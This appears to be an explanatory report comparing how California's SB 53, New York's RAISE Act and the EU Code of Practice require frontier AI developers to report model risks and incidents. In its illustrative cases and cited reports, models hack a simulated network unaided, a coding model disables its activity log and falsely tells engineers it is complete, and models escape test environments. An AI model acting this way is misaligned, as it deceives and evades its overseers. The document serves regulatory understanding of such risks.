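# Aligning AI Developers' Board Risk Reports with Mandated Frontier Model Disclosures

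## Who is told about a frontier model's risks

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model trained with more computing power than a threshold set in law. Such models write text and software, answer questions in most fields and increasingly carry out long tasks on their own. Only a few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These companies' safety teams test whether a model could help someone make a weapon, break into computer networks or escape the control of the people running it. The findings go to the company's managers, its board of directors, public authorities in the United States and Europe, and the public.

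For years, AI developers decided for themselves what to tell outsiders about their models' risks. In the opening findings of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, lawmakers credited the major developers with voluntarily publishing safety frameworks, but judged that not every developer reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public. California and the European Union now require such reporting, and New York will from January 2027.

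### The laws and their dates

The European rules are one chapter of the AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence, while the two American laws deal almost entirely with frontier models.

- **2 August 2025.** The AI Act's obligations for general-purpose models begin to apply. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives companies a year before enforcement, and gives models already on the market until 2 August 2027 to comply.
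- **29 September 2025.** Governor Gavin Newsom signs SB 53, having vetoed a stricter bill the year before. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as the first law of its kind in the country.
- **19 December 2025.** Governor Kathy Hochul signs New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, the RAISE Act.
- **1 January 2026.** SB 53 takes effect.
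- **27 March 2026.** Hochul signs an amendment that replaces most of RAISE with text close to California's. The law firm Wiley Rein traces the changes in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).
- **2 August 2026.** The European Commission can now demand documents, obtain access to models and impose fines. The maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).
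- **1 January 2027.** RAISE takes effect.

During the EU's year without fines, companies were already sending information to the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models. The Commission also describes technical meetings with the companies about how they assess and reduce risk.

Commentary from 2025 is a poor guide to RAISE because the law changed so much between its two signings. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* finds that the final version requires the same safety frameworks and public reports as SB 53. Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026 that requires a yearly independent audit from 2028 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

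### Which models and which companies

California and New York define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material change by the developer. Anyone who has trained such a model or begun to train one is a frontier developer.

A large frontier developer is one whose revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the duty to report on risk falls on this group. A smaller frontier developer must report critical safety incidents and publish basic facts about each model it releases, such as its supported languages and intended uses, but does not have to publish its risk assessments or send them to the state. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) uses the same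 figures as California's law, but applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York.

The EU threshold is ten times lower. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ operations. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced models. A model that has them counts as a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", EU law's closest equivalent to a frontier model.

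A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will, and can argue in the same notice that its model is less capable than presumed. The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold. The European rules have no revenue test, so a company with $100 million in revenue and a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations would have no duties under the two state laws, but would have the full set in Europe if it sold the model there.

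The rules also count computing power slightly differently. The European Commission's text of *Recital 111* includes computing power used to generate synthetic training data, which the state definitions do not mention. One model can therefore have two totals, and a developer close to either threshold would need to track both.

### The path of a single finding

Suppose a safety team tests a new model in a simulated corporate network. Without human direction, the model breaks in, copies the files and shuts down the machines. The model's developer is a large company that sells in Europe and the United States. It plans to release the model in the autumn, and its engineers already use it every day to write code.

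The team first writes up what test it ran, which settings it used and how often the model succeeded. Some companies may keep a common record, a single controlled body of evidence, findings and judgements from which they draw every report. If this company has one, the write-up belongs there.

Managers learn of the finding through a risk assessment, which they carry out under the company's frontier AI framework, the published document on how the company assesses and manages severe risks. (The EU equivalent is called a Safety and Security Framework.) SB 53 requires the framework to describe how the company reviews its assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively in-house. Someone therefore has to decide whether to go ahead with the autumn release and whether the engineers can keep using the model in the meantime.

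The directors learn of the finding, if at all, through the board report, which is whatever management gives the board or one of its committees about the models' risks and the state of the controls. The frontier laws contain little about this reporting. Directors have a general duty to oversee the company, but SB 53 prescribes no board report on model risk. It does require the company to share with its directors, at least once a quarter, the concerns that employees have raised through an anonymous internal channel and the company's responses. An anonymous complaint about the hacking test would therefore have a surer legal route to the board than the test result itself.

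Outside the company, the authorities receive the finding first. Because the engineers are using the model, the finding belongs in the internal-use summary, a confidential summary of catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models. The company sends this summary to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), normally every three months. From January 2027, it will also send one to a new office within the New York Department of Financial Services (the DFS office).

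Before releasing a model, the company sends the AI Office a more detailed document, the Model Report, which describes the model's systemic risks and what the company has done about them. The report is part of the EU's Code of Practice, which companies can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI has signed only the relevant chapter, on safety and security. A company that does not sign the Code must prove its compliance another way. If the model did in the real world what it did in the test, and the results were serious enough, the company would also have to send the authorities an incident report within a short deadline.

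The public learns of the risks last, from a transparency report that the company must publish by the time it releases the model. A system card, the technical document that developers commonly publish with a new model, meets this requirement. The report must summarise the risk assessment, the results and how far outside evaluators took part. The company may remove details to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. In this case, it would probably report that the model could break into the network but leave out how. In Europe, signatories to the Code of Practice also publish short summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports where that is necessary to reduce risk (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

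Both state laws require a transparency report only when a developer deploys a model, which they define as making it available to a third party. If the company became alarmed, cancelled the launch and kept the model for its own engineers, Cal OES would still receive its summary, but no transparency report would be due and the public might never learn of the test.

### Catastrophic risk and systemic risk

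Whether a finding belongs in a document also depends on the kind of risk the document covers. The state reports cover catastrophic risk and the Model Report covers systemic risk, two categories that only partly overlap.

The state definition has two parts, and a risk has to satisfy both. One concerns scale. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The other concerns what the model does in that incident, which must be one of the following:

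- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The statute links the casualty figure to the three kinds of conduct, so the mass harm has to arise from an incident in which the model does one of the three things. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, an explainer of the law, instead lists them as four separate ways to qualify. On that looser reading, any unsupervised theft by a model would count, however small.

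Lawmakers also excluded lawful activity of the federal government and information that anyone could find elsewhere in much the same form. Harm that a model causes in combination with other software is excluded unless the model contributed materially. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

The European Commission's text of *Article 3* defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to high-impact capabilities and has a significant impact on the EU market. The impact can come from the model's reach, or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, through the businesses that build on the model and the people who use their products. The definition sets no casualty or monetary threshold.

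That is broad enough to be hard to apply, and the Code of Practice narrows it. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; offensive hacking; and harmful manipulation. They must then look for others, and ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) gives major accidents, threats to critical sectors and damage to democratic processes as examples.

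| Risk | Catastrophic risk (California, New York) | Systemic risk (EU) |
|---|---|---|
| Expert help with a biological weapon that could kill thousands | Yes | Yes |
| An unsupervised cyberattack causing over $1 billion in property damage | Yes | Yes |
| The same attack with a human hacker directing the model | Probably not | Yes |
| Manipulation of voters on a large scale | No | Yes |
| Many small harms that add up across millions of users | No, because no single incident is large enough | Yes, if the effect on society is significant |
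| Mass harm from a model that the company uses only for its own research | Yes | Often not |

The third row matters for the hacking test. The model worked alone in that test, so a large enough attack would fit the state definition. If the model had succeeded only with a skilled person guiding each step, the state wording about human oversight would, on a plain reading, exclude the finding, but offensive hacking would still be on the Code's compulsory list. The company could then correctly omit the finding from its internal-use summary but discuss it at length in its Model Report.

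In the last row, the state definition is the broader one. It covers the development, storage and use of a model as well as its release, while the EU definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. But in its FAQ, the European Commission treats a model as being on the market if a company uses it in internal processes that are essential to providing a product or service to others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. An engineer's coding assistant might meet that test, depending on what the engineer is building.

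### One document or several

All of these documents can be based on the same tests, but their readers need different things from them. Directors oversee decisions about whether to launch and whether the safeguards are good enough. Cal OES and the DFS office receive warnings about dangers inside a company that outsiders could hardly discover themselves. The AI Office checks whether the company has met its obligations, and the public has to work out how much to trust the company.

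The legal consequences differ too. Anyone can read a transparency report, including journalists and opposing lawyers, whereas California and New York exempt internal-use summaries from their public-records laws. In both states, a large developer that makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk faces a civil penalty, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The maximum penalty in California is $1 million per violation. In New York it is $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one. European fines rise with the company's turnover. A board report normally goes to no regulator, so its writers can be franker, but it may be used as evidence against the company if the public version played down the risks. A company that has to produce all of these must therefore decide whether to write one document for every reader, several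 versions drawn from the same record, or separate reports.

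## What California and New York require developers to report

SB 53 placed California's reporting duties in sections 22757.12 and 22757.13 of the state's Business and Professions Code. New York's duties are in sections 1421 and 1422 of its General Business Law, which the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* rewrote. Both states require the same documents, and their statutes use mostly the same wording.

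| Document | Who must produce it | Recipient | Deadline | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | Large frontier developers | Anyone, on the company's website | Review every year; publish material changes within 30 days | Yes, with redactions |
| Transparency report | All frontier developers, with risk summaries from large ones | Anyone, on the company's website | Before or at deployment of a new or substantially modified model | Yes, with redactions |
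| Internal-use summary | Large frontier developers | Cal OES; the DFS office | Every three months or another reasonable schedule | No |
| Incident report | All frontier developers | Cal OES; the DFS office | California: 15 days from discovery. New York: 72 hours from a determination or a reasonable belief | No |
| Urgent incident warning | All frontier developers | The police or another suitable authority | 24 hours | Not specified |

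### The framework

A large frontier developer must write, publish, implement and comply with a framework. A developer that breaks its own framework violates the law in both states, so a promise in the framework to have outside experts test every model before release becomes a legal duty. This also gives developers a reason to make few specific commitments, because a framework with fewer of them is harder to break.

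Both statutes list ten topics. Seven of them are technical standards, capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessors, updates to the framework, incident response and the security of unreleased model weights (the numerical parameters that training produces). The other three bear most directly on reporting inside the company:

- how the company reviews its assessments and safeguards when it decides whether to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally";
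- its "internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes";
- how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including "risks resulting from a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms".

The governance clause mentions no board, committee or responsible officer. One company could answer it with a paragraph about an internal safety group and another with a full account of who reports to whom. A California State Assembly committee noted in its analysis that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures".

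California requires a company to describe how it "approaches" the ten topics, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. Morrison Foerster treats the two requirements as identical, and one framework can serve both states. But New York's wording gives officials a stronger basis for objecting to a framework that lacks detail, so a company that publishes only one would be safer writing it to New York's standard.

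California has not yet settled how much detail it expects in developers' frameworks. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), an implementation report published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in November 2026, includes this among the early choices that will shape how the state manages AI risk for years. One of the report's thirteen writers has since moved to Cal OES.

### The transparency report

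Every frontier developer must publish its website address, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, languages, output types, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A large developer's risk summaries must also cover the other steps it took under its framework. Neither state sets a minimum length or level of detail for these summaries.

A company must report again when it deploys a "substantially modified" version of a model. The company's own framework explains how it decides which modifications are substantial, so a developer that changes its models every few weeks has some control over how often it must report. Giving a model to outsiders mainly so that they can develop or evaluate it does not count as deployment, so external testers may work with it for months before any report is due.

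Neither statute requires a company to update a transparency report when it learns something new about a model it has already released. Suppose the safety team repeats its hacking test with better tools a month after launch, and the model does far more damage. If the model has not changed, no new transparency report is due. But the company would run a legal risk if it kept repeating the old conclusion in public.

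### The internal-use summary

The statutes define the required content of the confidential summary only as "a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use". They do not require the company to list its internal models, describe its test methods, give results, state how certain it is or name the person responsible. Cal OES's web page, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, links to a secure submission portal and repeats the statutory sentence. Neither Cal OES nor the DFS office appears to have issued rules on what a summary must contain.

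A summary of the hacking test could run to ten pages and give the success rate, the safeguards around the engineers' version and the remaining doubts, or it could state in two sentences that the company assessed the risk of cyberattack from internal use and judged it acceptable. Either could pass as a summary. The ban on misleading statements limits how much a company can leave out, because a short summary that left Cal OES believing the model could not carry out such an attack might break the law even if each sentence were true.

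The word "any" leaves another gap. A company that did no assessment in a quarter could argue that it has nothing to summarise. But the company must describe in its framework how it assesses the risk from internal use, and it must comply with that framework. If it committed there to an assessment every quarter, skipping one would itself be a violation.

California lets a developer set a different reasonable schedule by informing Cal OES in writing. In New York, the developer must request the schedule and the DFS office must agree to it. A developer that preferred to report every six months could arrange that in California by notifying Cal OES, but would still owe New York a summary every three months unless the DFS office agreed.

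The confidentiality rules also differ slightly. Cal OES must restrict the summaries to staff with a specific need to know, and California's clause on forwarding documents covers incident reports and employees' disclosures but does not mention the summaries. In New York, the DFS office may pass the summaries it receives to other government bodies, and must consider sending them to the state's Attorney General where appropriate. Anyone writing the New York version should therefore assume that the lawyers who would bring a case against the company may read it.

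New York's exemption from public-records requests also appears to contain a drafting error. It covers reports on internal use "pursuant to" section 1421, although section 1422 is the section that requires them. The legislature's intent to exempt these reports is clear enough, since section 1422 provides for confidential submission, but a company filing sensitive material may want the DFS office to confirm that the exemption applies.

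### What the summaries leave out

Kwon and Casper (2026) give the fullest criticism of these rules in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*. They wrote in January, before Governor Hochul signed the amendment, but the final law also includes the provisions they discuss.

The model a developer uses internally can differ substantially from the one its customers receive. Developers often use "helpful-only" versions in-house, which comply with any request, and may let them read private code, run programs on company servers or start new training runs. Test results for the public version may therefore be a poor guide to the risk from the internal one. If a company copied the findings from its system card into its internal-use summary, the summary could describe the public model instead of the one used internally.

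Kwon and Casper first object that neither state defines "extensively". The term might refer to how many employees use a model, how long they use it, how many company systems are connected to it or how heavily the company relies on its output. This matters less than they suggest, because "extensively" appears only in the framework clause on reviewing assessments before a decision. The duty to send summaries covers "internal use" without qualification, so a company cannot avoid reporting an assessment by arguing that only a few engineers used the model. But it could avoid the decision review for a long time if use spread gradually and nobody declared it extensive.

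They also point out that internal models change continuously. A company might assess a model in January, then fine-tune it and connect it to new tools every day in February. By March the model could be considerably more capable, yet each change might have been too small to count as material under the company's own criteria. The state would then hear nothing about the model until the next quarterly summary.

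The hardest objection to answer is that outsiders learn too little about models that companies use only internally. When a company releases a model, customers, journalists and independent researchers all learn something about it. They have no such access to a model that stays inside the company, and the state receives only a summary, without the test data or incident logs behind it. New York's register will identify the companies but not their internal models.

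Ziosi and the other Carnegie writers take a more favourable view of SB 53. They describe it as a "trust but verify" law, under which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check their claims. For internal use, the statute relies much more on trust than on verification, because it gives Cal OES no express power to demand the assessment behind a summary, interview the people who wrote it or test the model. The Carnegie writers accept that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment.

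### Incident reports

Both states define a critical safety incident as one of four events:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

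The first three require actual harm. If a thief copied the weights of a company's best model, the company would have nothing to report under these laws unless someone was hurt. The simulated break-in is not an incident either, because nothing happened outside the test.

*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) reports dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms, and it recommends wider incident reporting. An escape that injured nobody and caused less than catastrophic damage would count as a reportable incident only if the model had also deceived its developer in the way the fourth definition requires. The Carnegie paper likewise recommends that California make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

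The two states' reporting deadlines run from different events. California allows 15 days from "discovering the critical safety incident" but does not define discovery. (The enacted law differs from the Assembly committee's analysis, which counts the 15 days from the incident itself.) New York allows 72 hours from when the company determines that an incident has occurred or learns facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that one has.

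Suppose a coding model switches off part of its activity log and then tells engineers the log is complete, in circumstances that show a materially greater catastrophic risk. The safety team has enough evidence for a reasonable belief at 9 a.m. on Monday and reaches a firm conclusion on Friday. New York's deadline is 9 a.m. on Thursday if counted from the evidence, or the following Monday if counted from the conclusion. The statute joins the two starting points with "or" and does not state which prevails. The earlier one is the safer choice, because otherwise a company could extend the deadline by delaying its decision. In California, even counting from the first Monday, the company would have until Tuesday, 15 days later.

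If a company discovers that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, both states require it to warn an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency, within 24 hours. Neither statute makes clear whether this warning replaces the ordinary incident report, so a cautious company would send both.

The report can be short. The states' reporting forms must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened and whether internal use was involved. A developer that learns more later may amend the report but does not have to. A report written under New York's 72-hour limit could therefore remain on file uncorrected after the company learns that parts of it are wrong, while its California report, written days later, gives the corrected version.

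Both states exempt these reports from public-records requests. Each office will instead publish anonymised, aggregated incident information in a yearly report, starting on 1 January 2027 in California and a year later in New York. Either office may also designate a federal reporting rule that developers can follow in place of the state's own incident rule. New York would still require developers to send the state a copy of each federal report when they file it, which California's SB 53 does not require.

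### What a company may redact

Both states allow developers to redact information to protect secrets, security or public safety, or when another law requires it. Developers may not redact information because they fear embarrassment or a lawsuit. They must keep the unredacted information for five years.

The retention rule preserves the unredacted information as evidence. If someone later alleges that a transparency report concealed a dangerous result, the Attorney General could seek the original and compare it with the report. Neither statute requires companies to send the state this information routinely.

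The redaction clause covers only documents that a company publishes, so it gives no express right to redact parts of an internal-use summary. A company hardly needs that right, because it decides what goes into the summary. It can leave material out of this confidential summary without any indication, whereas readers of a redacted public report normally learn that something is missing.

### False and misleading statements

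Frontier developers of any size may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they have implemented and complied with their frameworks.

Both bans extend beyond the required documents. On a plain reading, they also cover blog posts, interviews with the chief executive and presentations to customers. A company that checks its transparency report line by line but lets its marketing staff describe the same model freely still runs much of the risk of violating them.

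The exception protects a statement only if it was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances. Suppose the company announces that its new model cannot attack a network without human help, but the safety team's test showed that it can. If the executive who approved the announcement knew of the test, the good-faith condition fails. If the executive sincerely believed the claim but had never asked the safety team, the statement may still have been unreasonable. A court would probably want to know who had received the result and when, and would likely check any board report that described it.

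There is more room for honest disagreement, because two experts can examine the same test and differ on whether a real attack would succeed. A company that adopted the more optimistic view after careful review, and recorded its reasons, would have a reasonable defence even if that view turned out to be wrong.

### Penalties

A large developer faces a civil penalty in either state if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a forbidden statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. The penalty depends on the severity of the violation, up to each state's maximum. In California, only the Attorney General can sue for it, and New York's law creates no private right to sue.

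Neither law specifies how to count violations. If each missing document counts separately, a company that sent no internal-use summaries for a year could owe up to $4 million in California and $10 million in New York, where the maximum penalty triples after the first violation. The combined $14 million would be less than 3% of annual revenue for a company that just meets the $500 million revenue threshold. The sum would matter little to larger companies, so the publicity of a lawsuit may deter them more than the penalty.

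Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents and tell the truth about catastrophic risk, but the penalty clauses in both statutes apply only to large frontier developers. Other laws, such as those against fraud, might still apply to smaller developers that don't comply.

### Where New York goes further

A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement with the DFS office and paying its share of the office's costs. The statement lists the company's names and addresses, three contacts and its major owners. A privately held company must list everyone who owns at least 5% of it or did so in the previous five years. The company must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information materially changes or the model changes owners. The DFS office can impose a penalty, after notice and a hearing,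 of $1,000 for each day that a statement is missing or remains false.

The office, formally the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Companies have until 1 January 2027 to register. A week after the portal opened, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce RAISE and other AI safety laws and began hiring for it.

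Kwon and Casper note that New York's RAISE Act has no equivalent of the protections in California's SB 53 for staff who report dangers. It therefore also lacks California's requirement to pass employees' anonymous concerns to the directors every quarter.

The larger difference is that New York can add to its requirements without passing another law. Cal OES may adopt regulations that designate federal incident rules as substitutes, but SB 53 gives it no general power to decide what reports must contain. California's Department of Technology will recommend changes to the law's main definitions each year, but only the legislature can make them. New York's DFS office can adopt rules to implement all of RAISE and can consider further reporting or publication requirements. The statute's examples include information about what happened after an incident and the direct submission of frameworks to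 the office.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the department has been a leading cybersecurity regulator for almost a decade and may seek a similar role in AI. If it does, New York could well issue the first detailed rules on what an internal-use summary must contain. A proposed second version of RAISE would also require independent audits, according to StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026).

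## What the EU Code of Practice requires in a Model Report

The EU Code of Practice is far more specific about what a Model Report must contain than the California and New York statutes, which give companies little more than a few sentences on what to include in a filing. The Code's instructions span seven measures, the longest of which lists eleven items in the text that the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces.

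### The Code and the law behind it

Article 55 of the AI Act requires any company that provides a model with systemic risk to evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing; assess and mitigate the systemic risks; track and report serious incidents; and protect the model and its infrastructure from attack. These duties are binding, but the article does not mention a Model Report, which the Code introduced.

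*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, divides the duties into ten commitments, including one on who inside the company is responsible for systemic risk. The Commission has confirmed that following the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, but the Code states that this is not conclusive evidence. A signatory that delivers every document on time could still breach Article 55 if its tests are poor. Delivering a report a week late would break the Code but not necessarily the law.

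The European Commission lists 21 signatories besides xAI, and Meta is not among them. Most of the 21 are smaller developers that the chapter may never affect, since it applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. The chapter's drafters assumed about 5 to 15 such providers, and warned that the EU's computing threshold could soon capture hundreds of models.

A company that has not signed the Code has no template and need not adopt the Code's format or update timetable, but it must persuade the AI Office that its own methods fulfil Article 55. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office now expects companies to have signed the Code or to comply with its three chapters in another way. If so, the Code is also the standard for non-signatories, and they would be wise to use its headings as a checklist.

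### What goes into the report

The company writes the report before it places a model on the market. The report may refer to documents the AI Office already has, and it may cover several models if the company cannot explain its safeguards for one without the others. Small and medium-sized companies may give less detail.

Measure 7.1 covers the model and its uses. The company describes in general terms the model's architecture, training, capabilities and tendencies, and how it differs from the company's other models. It also describes each version on the market or in use, and how the versions differ in safeguards and risks. For the model in the hacking test, that would include the version the engineers use. The company also supplies the principles it intends the model to follow, the topics the model should refuse, and the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a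 user types anything.

The core of the report is the company's reasons for going ahead with the model, which Measure 7.2 requires. The company must justify in detail why the systemic risks are acceptable, name the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail, and describe how it made the decision, including any influence from outside evaluators or governments. The result is close to a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

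The company sets its own standard for acceptable risk. In its framework, it defines measurable risk tiers, based on what a model can do, and the safeguards each tier requires. It must also leave a safety margin, because the model may improve after testing, the testers may have missed some of its abilities, and attackers may get around the safeguards.

Suppose a model reaches the company's second tier if it can break into an ordinary corporate network without help, and the third if it can do the same to a well-defended one. The simulated attack puts the model in the second tier. The company might argue that the risk is acceptable because the public version refuses such requests and software monitors its use for signs of an attack. It would also have to state that this argument fails if someone publishes a reliable way around the refusals.

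Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, objects that the AI Office still cannot see the judgements behind such claims, including what counts as a conclusive test or when to stop testing, because companies do not have to disclose them as decisions. This slightly overstates the problem for signatories, who must explain the decision to proceed and, under Measure 10.1, keep track of other key decisions and provide them on request. But the criticism holds for many smaller choices. For example, the report would probably show that the hacking tests lasted two weeks without explaining why the company stopped then.

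### The evidence behind the judgement

Measure 7.3 requires the most detail. The company must describe how it identified and analysed the risks, what it assumed about the model's use, and how likely and severe it thinks the harm would be. It can express likelihood and severity as ranges of probabilities and euros or with a word such as "moderate", so two companies' estimates of the same risk could be hard to compare.

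The company must include all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks, not only the reassuring ones. It must explain how it ran and scored each test, how the scores compare with human performance where that applies, and what it did to draw out the model's full abilities. It must also compare the risk when safeguards are in place with the risk from the model at full capability.

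For each relevant evaluation, the report must contain at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. If the model broke into a network in 3 of 100 attempts, five random samples would include none of the successes about 86% of the time. But the Code also requires the report to include any individual run that materially informs the understanding of a risk, and the AI Office can ask for a larger random sample.

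The company must describe the access and resources that its testers had. Elsewhere the Code suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, which gives the AI Office something to compare a two-week test with. The rest of the measure covers safeguards and plans:

- every safety measure, how it holds up against deliberate attack and what its limitations are;
- the attackers against whom the company protects the model, and the security measures it has taken;
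- how the company intends to develop the model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI models.

The Code's minimum for the second item includes a group comparable to ten experienced hackers with several months and up to €1 million to spend.

Under Measure 7.4, the company attaches any available reports from the independent evaluators and security reviewers it used, and explains its choice of evaluator. The evaluators and reviewers decide whether to publish their findings, and existing confidentiality agreements still apply, so the AI Office may not see everything they wrote. A company may go without outside evaluators if the model is no riskier than one it has already assessed, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified. In the second case, it must count the lack of outside testing as additional uncertainty when it assesses the risk.

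Measure 7.5 covers developments that could change the risk from AI more widely. Examples include a new architecture that greatly improves efficiency and a model whose written reasoning has become harder for people to follow. A company might consider some of this its most valuable commercial information, but the AI Office receives it under the AI Act's confidentiality rules.

### Updates and delivery dates

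Measure 7.6 requires a company to update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the report's justification. These grounds include a change in the model's abilities or use, a serious incident or near miss, and better test methods that show the original assessment was materially inaccurate. In the earlier example, where a safety team repeats its hacking test a month after launch and finds far more damage, the Code would almost certainly require an updated Model Report, although neither state would require a new transparency report.

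The incident or near miss can involve a similar model from another company. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that by September 2026, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had all disclosed that their models had reached real companies' systems during tests. Any other signatory with a comparable model would have had reason to review its own report.

The Code requires companies to complete these updates within "a reasonable amount of time". If a company deliberately changes a model, though, it must finish the new assessment and the update before making the change available on the market. A company must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, unless the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools are unchanged, a more capable model is less than a month away, or the model qualifies for the lighter treatment described below. Each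 update includes a version number, a date and a log of what changed and why.

Measure 7.7 requires the company to give the AI Office the report by the time the model goes on the market, and to send any update within five business days of confirming it. An update is confirmed once it has received the company's internal approvals, so a slow approval process delays the start of the five days.

The AI Office may allow a delay of up to 15 business days if it believes the company is acting in good faith. A company that launched on Monday 5 October could then deliver the full report as late as Monday 26 October. In the meantime, it must send an interim report with its reasons for proceeding and any material changes to the wider risks, but the AI Office would not have most of the evidence until the full report arrived.

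The AI Office receives the Model Report without redactions, except where national security law requires them. The company cannot withhold a result from it because the result is commercially sensitive, although it can do so in a public transparency report.

### Lighter duties and public summaries

A company has fewer duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. The reference model must have been on the market before the Code was published in July 2025, or have undergone a full risk assessment and been covered by a Model Report. The company must also know enough about the reference model's design and safeguards to make the comparison, and is presumed to if it built that model.

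The new model qualifies for a given risk if the company foresees no materially different way for the harm to occur, the model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks (apart from minor gains that do not materially raise the risk), and the company knows of no other difference that would materially increase the risk. A smaller, cheaper version of an existing model would be a typical candidate. The model in the hacking test might qualify for biological risk but not for cyberattacks.

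A model that qualifies for a given risk still needs a Model Report, which must justify the comparison with the reference model. But the company doesn't need outside evaluators for that risk, and if the model qualifies for every identified risk, the company can also skip the six-monthly updates. If the reference model later loses its status, the company has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

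For other models, Measure 10.2 requires a company to publish a summary of the Model Report, but only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". This gives the company considerable room to decide that it needs to publish little or nothing. The summary describes the results and safeguards at a high level, and the company may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken its safeguards. Unlike the California and New York laws, the Code does not require the company to describe what it removed.

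Measure 10.1 requires the company to keep detailed descriptions of the model, its evaluations and its safeguards for at least ten years after the model goes on the market.

### Serious incidents

Incident reports are separate from the Model Report and fall under Commitment 9. The deadline depends on the harm.

| What the model directly or indirectly led to | First report due |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
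| A serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights or a model copying out its own | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The reporting deadline runs from when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough. The first report covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model's role and the company's response. A root-cause analysis can follow later. The company must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Companies are therefore more likely to correct an early mistake than in California or New York, where amending a report is optional.

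Unlike the states' rules, the Code's five-day deadline for stolen weights also applies when nobody is hurt.

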